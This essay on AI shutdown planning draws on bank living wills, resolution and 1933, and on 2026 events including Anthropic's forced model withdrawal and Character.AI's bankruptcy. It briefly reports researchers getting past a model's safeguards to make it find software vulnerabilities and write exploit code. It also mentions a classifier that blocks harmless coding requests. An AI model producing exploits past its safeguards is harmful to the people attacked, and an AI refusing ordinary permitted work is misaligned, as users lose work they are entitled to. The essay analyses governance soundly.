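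Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that each release added little risk. They also note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a costly pause. Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

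Even so, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic partly answered this in June, when it proposed a legal power to block dangerous releases.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder. The policy's old escape clause applied when a rival reached a dangerous threshold first, but Anthropic is now willing to get there first. Mowshowitz fears that companies will use a worse competitor as an excuse for almost any release.

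Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had said so. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". At least some of that impression came from Anthropic's own staff. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

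Another defence is that the politics have changed. A safety researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that they could no longer plausibly do so. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed. Their pessimism looked less justified by July, when Anthropic and OpenAI backed a call for international tools to slow AI development.

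### The case for stopping alone

Some critics accept Anthropic's account of the competition and still want it to stop building more powerful models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", but thinks Anthropic should stop and campaign for everyone to pause. He would not want it to stop merely because of the old policy, since it would then look like a company that was hampered by its own rules and wanted to hold others back.

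A more radical proposal is for one frontier developer to close and announce that it has found no way to make its product safe. Companies have warned about AI for years while building it, so their warnings are easy to discount. A company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to ignore. Its closure would also test its rivals' claim that they would slow down if others did. Before closing, it could spend its remaining money on safety research and on pushing for an agreement, using existing models.

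Even an ordinary pause could have some of this effect. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to deal with the collective problem. A company that reported that the risk was too high but released its model anyway would not get the same reaction.

Rivals would influence how people interpreted a company's decision to stop. One could tell investors that the technology had become powerful enough to frighten a competitor into quitting, and that its own safety methods were better. Sceptics might say that the company had left because it was losing. The company's staff could join competitors or start new ones, and a government that considered the technology vital to national security might give the company's chips and model weights to another contractor. Few if any large companies have closed a thriving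 business because they thought the product was too dangerous, so there is little evidence about what would follow.

A permanent shutdown also pushes s towards its maximum, because customers need a replacement. If all of A's activity moved in the earlier example, B would have 2 units and total risk would be 4. The shutdown would then reduce total risk only if B became more than a quarter safer. New laws prompted by the shutdown could make B that much safer, but a company would have to close before it knew whether they would. A pause is a weaker signal, but it moves less activity and the company can reverse it.

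### What developers expect to lose

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 is the clearest evidence that people in the industry expect a company to lose out if it pauses alone. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). The full text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for the tools to slow down in case the world needs them, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

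By a count from the first evening, the letter had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that was almost 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, but about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

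Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by racing even if it knew the others had slowed down. Anthropic's policy describes an easier problem, because the company says it would match careful competitors if it had strong evidence that they were being careful. Companies with that attitude mainly need a way to check on one another, while those in a true prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties for cheating.

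It isn't clear which kind of problem the industry has. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that wanted proof that its rivals were behaving well would normally welcome audits that applied to everyone.

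The letter shows what its signatories expect, and many of them are well placed to judge. They also work for companies that profit from continuing, and they signed before either of the OpenAI pauses that might have tested their prediction.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost it

Anthropic did not stop when OpenAI paused in August. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need one on its most capable models because of the safeguards described in its own 186-page report. It maintained that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that the companies had swapped their usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. Their different decisions might put them on different release schedules.

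That may have been correct, since the test doesn't require B to stop if B's models really are safer. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards while it stood to gain from OpenAI's delay. The disagreement also shows that a pause by one company places little obligation on the others.

OpenAI lost less ground than the predictions might suggest. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, and promoted it as a "generational leap". Five days later it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' most famous open problems. The safety work probably delayed Astra somewhat, but OpenAI was still competing at the front of the field.

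It is less clear how rivals responded to the September pause. Near the end of it, OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up a planned release and at least several weeks of sales from a newer model. That loss was observed, though its size is unknown.

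However, evidence from a few people suggests that a pause can help a developer keep some of the staff it most needs for safety work. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left in the months around the August pause, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he did not want to contribute to a race between the two companies.

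None of this disproves the prediction that a long pause, such as six months without a new model, would be ruinous. OpenAI's pauses were short, covered only some of its work and left its products on sale, so s was probably low. But they do show that a developer can withstand a stop of a few weeks, and a shutdown plan could include one of that length without waiting for rivals.

### The bank holiday of 1933

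Banking's closest equivalent to a coordinated pause came in March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for a week after an attempt at a more limited closure had gone badly.

On 14 February, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to save one in Detroit. Silber (2009) explains in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the closure convinced people elsewhere that their own banks were unsafe. Ohio and Indiana tried to calm depositors by promising not to close their banks, but Maryland closed its banks within two weeks. Between 8 February and 8 March, the cash Americans held outside banks grew from about $5.5 billion to $7.25 billion. By the time Roosevelt took office on 4 March, banks in every state had closed or faced some restriction.

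New York's leading bankers had resisted a statewide closure because they thought it would hurt their prestige. Jabaily, in *Bank Holiday of 1933*, quotes them telling the governor that they "would rather stay open and take their beating". George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had a better objection. If New York's banks closed, his own bank would still have to pay out gold to foreigners, and banks in the rest of the country could not function without New York. He wanted a national closure instead. The big banks eventually supported a statewide one, provided the record showed they hadn't asked for it.

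Roosevelt's order took effect at 1 a.m. on 6 March. Officials sorted the banks into those that could reopen, those that needed reorganizing first and those that were insolvent. The first group began reopening on 13 March, but about 4,000 banks never reopened. By the end of the month, people had redeposited two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn during the panic.

This is a better precedent for an AI pause than an ordinary bank failure is. No bank could gain customers by staying open, so s was zero within the country, and most of the banks reopened. A government order aimed at one developer, like the restriction on Anthropic's models in June, leaves that developer's rivals free to take over the work, as a voluntary pause does.

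The national closure worked because one president had authority over every bank that mattered. The order also stopped banks from sending gold abroad. No American president can close Chinese AI developers, which is why the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument applies the displacement test to countries. It is a reason to seek an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that an American pause would fail, because that depends on how much of the work would move abroad and how dangerous it would be there.

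Restarting would be harder for AI as well. Scholars disagree about why the bank holiday succeeded. Zhang stresses that officials reviewed the whole banking system instead of just a few troubled banks. Silber gives most of the credit to emergency legislation and the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited cash, which together amounted to a guarantee of every deposit in the reopened banks. Other economists think the recovery began only when Roosevelt committed to raising prices. Silber counters that share prices rose by 15 percent on the first day of trading after the closure.

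The officials had only a few days to examine thousands of banks, and one historian of the crisis found that they had no standards for deciding which should reopen. The reopening could still work because depositors who believe their money is safe stop withdrawing it, which makes the bank safer. An AI model doesn't become safer when people trust it, so developers resuming work after a shared pause would need better tests than the banks had in 1933.

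## Closing a company and stopping a model

Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 so that people could keep using them, and bank resolution still has that aim. When state officials closed Small Business Bank in Kansas on a Friday, its owners lost the bank, but customers were due to have a working branch again on Monday.

When a developer withdraws a dangerous model, the service has to stop, but the company can continue with the same shareholders and managers and keep selling its other products. A bank's living will is meant to produce the opposite result. If a plan like that worked perfectly for a dangerous model, the model would have a new owner and be running again after the weekend.

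The contrast depends on what counts as the service. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' notes needs the summaries, and an older model might write them well enough. The developer could then withdraw the newer model and keep the critical function going, much as the FDIC closes a bank and keeps its payments going. But this works only if the substitute can do the job without the dangerous ability. It would not work for a company that pays for a model to find unknown flaws in software, because the dangerous ability is the service the company needs.

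### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models under an export-control order, to which Anthropic objected. Although this was not a voluntary safety pause, it shows what happens when a developer has to switch off a leading model that people are using.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside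 the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law may treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been this broad. It did not publish the order to Anthropic or explain why it had singled out the company.

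Americans also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. LBC reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, which also offers the models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

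The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company thought a narrow workaround was a poor reason to recall a product, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

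On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the export controls with a letter in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). DW reports that he agreed to this after Anthropic undertook, among other things, to look for security problems and deal with them proactively. Bove (2026) reported Fable 5's return worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

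A bank in resolution usually comes back with the same branches and a different owner. Anthropic kept its owners, its managers and the weights throughout the Fable 5 shutdown, and no other company took over its customers. The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to check requests and block risky ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time.

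The documented effects on users were modest. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy credits. Within days, some users complained that the model had got worse.

However, this was an easy test of how much disruption a withdrawal causes. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but they had been able to use it for only three days, so few could have rebuilt their work around it. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be harder. The case is better evidence about Anthropic's controls, which could cut off everybody in an evening but couldn't cut off only one group of users.

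### What a bankrupt AI company owns

An AI company can also fail by running out of money. No agency like the FDIC would take it over, so it would go to bankruptcy court. Under Chapter 11, it could keep operating while it restructured its debts or looked for a buyer. Under Chapter 7, a trustee would sell what it owns and pay the creditors.

Nearly everything the company owns becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property available to pay creditors. But Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that it may be hard to work out what an AI company owns. Its product may combine its own code with licensed data, other companies' software and rented computers. Bankruptcy does not give the company any rights it lacked before.

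A company that trained its own model has the strongest claim to the weights. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, concentrates on companies with weaker claims. Some have adapted another firm's model, so they may hold valuable weights that they can't sell without that firm's consent. Others only pay for access to a model on somebody else's servers, and may have little to sell beyond a contract. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and provide it to customers, as frontier developers do.

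Even a frontier developer might have trouble with its licences. A bankrupt company can normally keep its useful contracts, drop the burdensome ones and transfer some to a buyer, even if a contract forbids transfers. Licences to use patents or copyrighted material are often an exception. In some parts of the US, including Delaware, where many companies file, a bankrupt company can't keep such a licence without the owner's consent, even if it doesn't plan to transfer it. A publisher that had licensed its archive to a developer could then use its right to refuse consent to bargain over the sale of the whole business.

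The legal protection for the weights themselves is also unclear. Copyright generally requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. Trade secret law may be the best protection available, but it covers only information that is valuable because it is secret. Buyers would have much less reason to pay for leaked weights, so creditors share the public's interest in good security.

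If a company promised customers that it would not pass on their personal information, it can sell that information in bankruptcy only if the sale fits the promise or the court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on how the sale would affect customers but cannot veto it. The Bankruptcy Code does not require any similar adviser on whether a model is safe to sell.

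### Why creditors would sell a model

The people running a bankrupt company have a duty to raise as much as they reasonably can for its creditors. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion. Its chips, cash and other property are worth $4 billion, and a buyer will pay $3 billion for the weights of its best model. If the company sells everything, creditors get 70 cents for each dollar they are owed. If it deletes the weights because it thinks the model is too dangerous, they get 40 cents. Creditors would therefore have good reason to ask the judge to prevent the deletion.

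An auction normally goes to the highest bidder, and the highest bidder for a dangerous ability may be the one most eager to use it. The FDIC auctions failed banks only to bidders it has approved. American law has no general list of organizations fit to own a frontier model. Export controls could exclude some foreign buyers, as the June order suggests.

Public safety can take priority over creditors in a bankruptcy. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the trustee of a bankrupt waste company wanted to abandon property holding contaminated oil because cleaning it up would cost more than the property was worth. The Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of state rules meant to protect public health from identified hazards. A judge might similarly refuse a sale that broke a law on dangerous models. But the ruling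 relied on existing environmental laws, and much less law covers model weights.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When Morgan Lewis wrote about these questions in June, there were almost no cases to learn from. A much bigger case began in October, when Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, saying their teenage children harmed or killed themselves after using its service. In 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

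Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed its high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, and said it wanted "value-maximizing transactions". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would wind the platform down only if no such bid appeared. A bank's living will has the same order of preference.

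Users' conversation records were among the most sensitive assets for sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raised privacy concerns in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia later set nine conditions for any sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the company's 48-page draft contract. The court ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The order also covers sales of the AI assets, though the ombudsman's job is to advise on privacy.

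On 14 November Character.AI named an opening bidder for its app and user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before and offered $10 million. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of accepting the opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Hong (2026) notes in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

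By then the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had asked the court to reject the sale. It involved more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes the states' description of the data. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and some users, including minors, had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The files also contained Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company's privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information. In Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complains that the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" to the highest bidder.

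On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its brand, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. Character.AI says the platform will keep running and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a hearing on 7 and 8 December was due to decide whether the sales could go through.

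Leaving out under-18s is a significant concession, and pressure from the states may have helped bring it about. But the company can exclude only the people it knows are minors, and some teenagers lie about their age. If it trained its models on minors' chats, the new owner will also get whatever the models learned from them, even if it doesn't get the chats themselves.

Families blamed the chatbots for their children's deaths, but in the bankruptcy the chatbots were an asset that the company had to preserve and sell. Withdrawing them on safety grounds might have ended the service but let the shareholders keep the company. The outcome is partly defensible because many adults liked the service and creditors got more money from a working platform than from a closed one. Nobody suggests that Character.AI's models, which are far from the frontier, could help someone build a weapon, but the same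 procedure would be more worrying for a model that could.

### Proposals for an AI crash

Politicians have started planning for many AI companies running out of money at once. On 28 October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, unveiled a resolution against using public money to rescue AI companies, or financial firms that become insolvent because they invested in AI. The resolution calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, where they would reorganize or sell their assets, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). It also calls for executives to answer for any unlawful conduct that contributed to a failure, for more disclosure of the industry's debts, and for help for households, workers and pension savers. It would state Congress's position without changing any law.

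The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes a similar position. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer, a fellow at the institute, warns that the AI boom looks increasingly like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for bailouts if it bursts.

Both proposals address only financial failure. They deal with who pays for the losses, as loss-absorbing capacity does for banks. Neither would cover a profitable developer with a dangerous model.

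Waters compared the danger to 2008, but the resolution relies on bankruptcy alone and leaves out the living wills and FDIC backstop that Congress added after that crisis. Bankruptcy is probably enough for most AI companies. If a frontier developer failed, however, ordinary bankruptcy without a bailout would mean auctioning its weights, and several developers might be selling at once, when prices were low and safety teams were losing their jobs. The government could refuse to rescue shareholders and still control what happens to the models, but it would need written rules for doing so.

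### Where two plans would conflict

A frontier developer may therefore need one plan for running out of money and another for stopping a dangerous model. Both plans would require some of the same preparation, such as listing where every copy of the weights is and who depends on each model, but they would often then require opposite actions.

| | If the company runs out of money | If the model is too dangerous |
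|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep them secret and sell them | Lock them away or delete every copy |
| Outsiders' access | Let bidders and their experts inspect the model | Let as few people as possible near it |
| Customers | Keep them, because a buyer will pay for them | Move them to another model |
| Staff | Cut the payroll to save cash | Keep the people who secure and monitor the model |
| Final decision | A judge, after hearing from creditors | The developer's leaders, or a regulator with the power to order a stop |

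The conflict is worst when one plan triggers the other. Suppose a developer has $3 billion in cash, takes in $1 billion a month and spends $1.1 billion, so its cash would last two and a half years. It then withdraws a dangerous model that brings in $750 million of its monthly income. If its costs stay the same, it now loses $850 million a month and runs out of cash in about three and a half months. It files for bankruptcy, and the model it withdrew may be the most valuable asset it has left to sell.

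The developer could delete the weights before it filed for bankruptcy. Creditors might then sue its directors for destroying valuable property just before the company failed, so cautious directors would hesitate. A contract promising an outside body to delete the weights might not help much, since a bankrupt company can drop burdensome contracts, which could leave the outside body with only a claim for damages. A legal order to keep the model offline would be harder for creditors to get around and would give the directors a defence, but the developer would need to get that order while it could still pay its bills.

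## Which features of living wills an AI shutdown plan could use

Much of the preparation behind a living will is useful for AI shutdown planning, but a developer that has to stop a dangerous model can't follow a plan to find it a new owner. American banks have filed living wills since 2012, so there is some evidence of which parts help when a bank fails. Of the ten features below, two would work for AI unchanged, six would need altering, and two wouldn't work at all.

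| Feature | What it does in a bank | What threatens it in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of dependencies | Shows which staff, systems and contracts keep the bank going | Very little, since a developer also needs to know what will break | Unchanged |
| Decisions assigned in advance | Settles who acts, and when, as the bank weakens | Leaders lose sales to rivals if they stop | Altered: one independent person can order a short stop |
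| Rehearsal | Shows whether staff can do what the plan requires | Very little, since a developer can practise more realistically than a bank | Unchanged |
| Data ready for an outside authority | Helps the FDIC and bidders value the bank quickly | No agency is ready to take over, and some of the data would help a thief | Altered: test results and customer lists, but not weights |
| Regular resubmission | Keeps the plan up to date | Models change faster than the filing cycle | Altered: a new version for each major model |
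| Public summary | Tells investors and the public how the bank could fail safely | Investors rarely price the danger to outsiders | Altered: a short notice aimed at customers |
| Review with penalties | Makes banks fix plans that regulators don't find credible | Nobody agrees on how to measure danger | Altered: reviewers judge a drill |
| Financial triggers | Close the bank before its losses grow | Danger can rise along with profits | Not at all |
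| Loss-absorbing capacity | Makes investors bear the losses | Money can't repair the worst harms | Altered: a reserve that pays for stopping |
| Transfer to a new owner | Keeps services running | The new owner would be running the dangerous model | Not at all |

### The FDIC's 2026 proposal

Large American banks are subject to two planning rules. The Dodd-Frank Act requires living wills that cover a whole banking group and assume that its holding company goes to bankruptcy court. The FDIC has a separate rule for large insured banks, which it would take over itself if they failed. Silicon Valley Bank filed a plan under the FDIC's rule in 2022, but the plan was not used.

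The FDIC now wants to cut that rule back. On 9 June 2026 its chairman, Travis Hill, called for less narrative from banks and faster access to their operating data (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). According to the ABA Banking Journal, the board voted unanimously later that month to propose a new rule. The new rule would remove more than half of the current content requirements and rename the plans "resolution submissions".

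The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) lists the requirements the FDIC proposes to drop. Banks would no longer have to invent a failure scenario, choose a strategy for their own resolution, estimate what they would sell for or predict the effect on the economy. The FDIC would also stop judging whether the plans were credible. It would instead ask for a map of each bank's computer systems, the times of day when the bank finishes processing deposits and loans, and the names of key staff who also work for an affiliated company. The rule would apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks it now covers.

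Hill argues that the FDIC and the buyers decide how to sell a failed bank during the failure itself, so a strategy the bank wrote years earlier is of little use to them. The events of 2023 support this. Jonathan Gould heads the agency that supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he guesses that nobody had planned for what the FDIC did with Silicon Valley Bank. It set up a temporary bank for insured deposits on the Friday, then guaranteed all deposits on the Sunday. Gould, who used to draft resolution plans, describes them as the product of a long compliance exercise and doubts that a director of a failing bank could find much of use in one.

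*FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* reports that the industry is split over the proposal. Some people say the discarded details have little practical value, while critics worry that regulators would have less information and that it would be older. The critics' worry seems stronger to me than the other side suggests, because data goes out of date faster than strategy does.

A three-year-old map of computer systems could mislead the people relying on it. The FDIC would partly address this by requiring banks to report material changes between filings.

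Other critics object to Hill's preference for selling a whole bank over a weekend. In *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs*, an American Banker article about an earlier round of changes in 2025, law professor Michael Ohlrogge argues that the FDIC gets better prices when buyers can choose which assets they want. Another law professor, Art Wilmarth, warns that selling big banks to other big banks makes the problem of bank size worse. These objections are good ones in banking, but they matter little for a dangerous model because it shouldn't be sold.

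An AI developer could copy only some of the FDIC's cuts, because its own engineers will carry out the shutdown plan. The FDIC runs the resolution of an insured bank, so it mostly needs facts from the bank and can work out the strategy itself. In the European Union, the authorities already write banks' resolution plans, using data that the banks supply. Gould finds it more sensible for a bank to write its own plan under Dodd-Frank, because managers have a real part in preparing a bankruptcy. By the same reasoning, a developer should write its own shutdown plan. The plan should give the engineers the steps in order, with names and phone numbers, and can leave out the long imagined scenarios.

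### Maps and data

Most of the information the FDIC requests from banks has a close equivalent in AI. The FDIC asks for processing times because it needs to know when it can cleanly stop moving money. An AI developer has the same problem if a customer's AI agent is halfway through a payroll when the model goes offline. The FDIC also asks about shared staff because they may be hard to keep after a bank fails. At an AI developer, the engineer who knows how to move customers to an older model may also be busy training the next one.

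A dependency map would show hidden links like the one in Mehta's Model X. It also needs to show who the users are. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Banks have to identify their depositors, but an AI developer may know little more about a business customer than its billing details, and that customer may have built the model into a product used by thousands of others. Large customers would therefore have to tell the developer when someone's safety depends on the model.

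The map takes little work to make compared with the rest of a living will. It is useful even if the developer never has to withdraw anything quickly, because ordinary outages break the same connections that a withdrawal would.

Preparing data for outsiders is harder to copy in an AI shutdown plan. The FDIC wants banks to be able to fill a virtual data room for bidders within a set time. A companion proposal would adjust a bank's insurance premiums if it could do this and give the FDIC access to its systems or service providers. Even banks that like the shorter filings are wary of giving the FDIC this access. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, wrote that this part was not appropriate for those banks, and the American Bankers Association asked for clear safeguards on confidential data, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

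A developer has more reason than a bank to be careful about what it puts in its data room, because a stolen copy of a dangerous model can't be recovered. The data room should hold the test results, the list of places where the model is running, the incident records and the company's stated reasons for thinking the model was safe. An official can use these to decide whether a stop should continue without needing a copy of the weights. Evaluators who have to run the model can do so on the developer's premises.

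### Practice

Zhang thinks officials discarded the plans in 2023 partly because they were reluctant to try an untested tool in a panic. Zhang wants Congress to extend the resolution regime to "almost-too-big-to-fail" firms. The failure of one of these firms would do real damage, but regulators could plausibly let it go through resolution without immediately endangering the whole financial system. Regulators would gain experience with resolution and show other firms that they were willing to use it.

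Developers could easily do something similar by using the emergency procedure for some routine retirements of old models, including the phone calls, the notices to customers and the search for copies. Staff who had done this several times would be less likely to hesitate over shutting down a more valuable model.

But practice on small cases may not be enough. The FDIC had closed thousands of banks before 2023, yet *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general (FDIC OIG), concluded that its readiness for large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature" (quoted in Gould). The inspector general lists as unimplemented its recommendation for a training programme for the key staff who would carry out such a resolution. Retiring a model with few remaining users is likewise weak evidence that a company can withdraw its most popular one.

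A developer should also practise shutting down its best-selling model. It could move 5 percent of customers to an older model for a day and see what stops working. A bank can't do this because customers who found it closed for a drill might start a run. A drill might also have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the September incident did.

The FDIC has proposed ending mandatory tests of banks' capabilities and leaving an optional test of the data room, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). AI developers would do better to keep testing their capabilities and shorten their written plans instead.

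Officials may also have abandoned the plans because they expected them to do harm. Gould quotes the Swiss finance minister at the time, who said after the rescue of Credit Suisse that winding the bank up according to plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. If that was the reason, more practice might only have confirmed officials' fears. The same could happen in AI. If stopping a model would leave hospitals without a working substitute, executives and officials will look for reasons to keep it running, however often they have rehearsed. A drill is most useful when it reveals such customers early enough for the developer to prepare a substitute.

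### Who decides and who checks

The largest banks' living wills estimate how much capital and cash the bank would need in resolution, and the banks have built these estimates into their governance. Gould, whom banks once hired to check some of the models, thinks the models rely too heavily on assumptions. But a capital or cash level fixed in advance can at least prompt the directors to consider resolution before the bank has run out of money.

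A developer's directors have more reason than a bank's to delay a shutdown, because sales continue while they wait and rivals may gain when they stop. The plan should give one named person, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, the power to stop a model for 24 hours without anyone else's approval. Restarting should require the agreement of several people, including someone outside the company. By contrast, Title II of Dodd-Frank requires three approvals to begin a takeover. That caution makes sense when officials are about to wipe out shareholders, but a day's pause does much less damage.

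The banks' filing timetable is far too slow for AI. The eight largest American banks submitted plans in July 2015, and regulators took until April 2016 to reject five of them. An AI developer should revise its plan before it releases a major model or starts using one internally, and after any serious incident. Most revisions could be short, because the names, contacts and fallback models will change more often than the procedure.

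Someone also has to review the plans. The FDIC suspended its separate filings between 2018 and 2021, and Gould notes that the FDIC's inspector general blamed the poor state of the plans partly on the suspension and partly on a shortage of reviewers.

The 2016 rejections show that penalties can change what banks do. The banks rewrote their plans to fit new guidance, and some of them reorganized their subsidiaries, because regulators could ultimately have broken them up. Gould complains that the regulators judged the 2015 plans by expectations they had never published. Commenters on the FDIC's separate rule similarly called its credibility test subjective.

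An AI regulator could judge a developer's shutdown plan by drills. It would publish the requirements in advance and send someone to watch. The developer might have to move a tenth of customers to a substitute within four hours, for example, and account for every copy of the weights within a day. Judging a drill doesn't require agreement on how dangerous the model is. The penalty for failing could be a delay to the developer's next major release, which would be easier to justify than breaking up the company and would affect the part of the business that most needs the plan.

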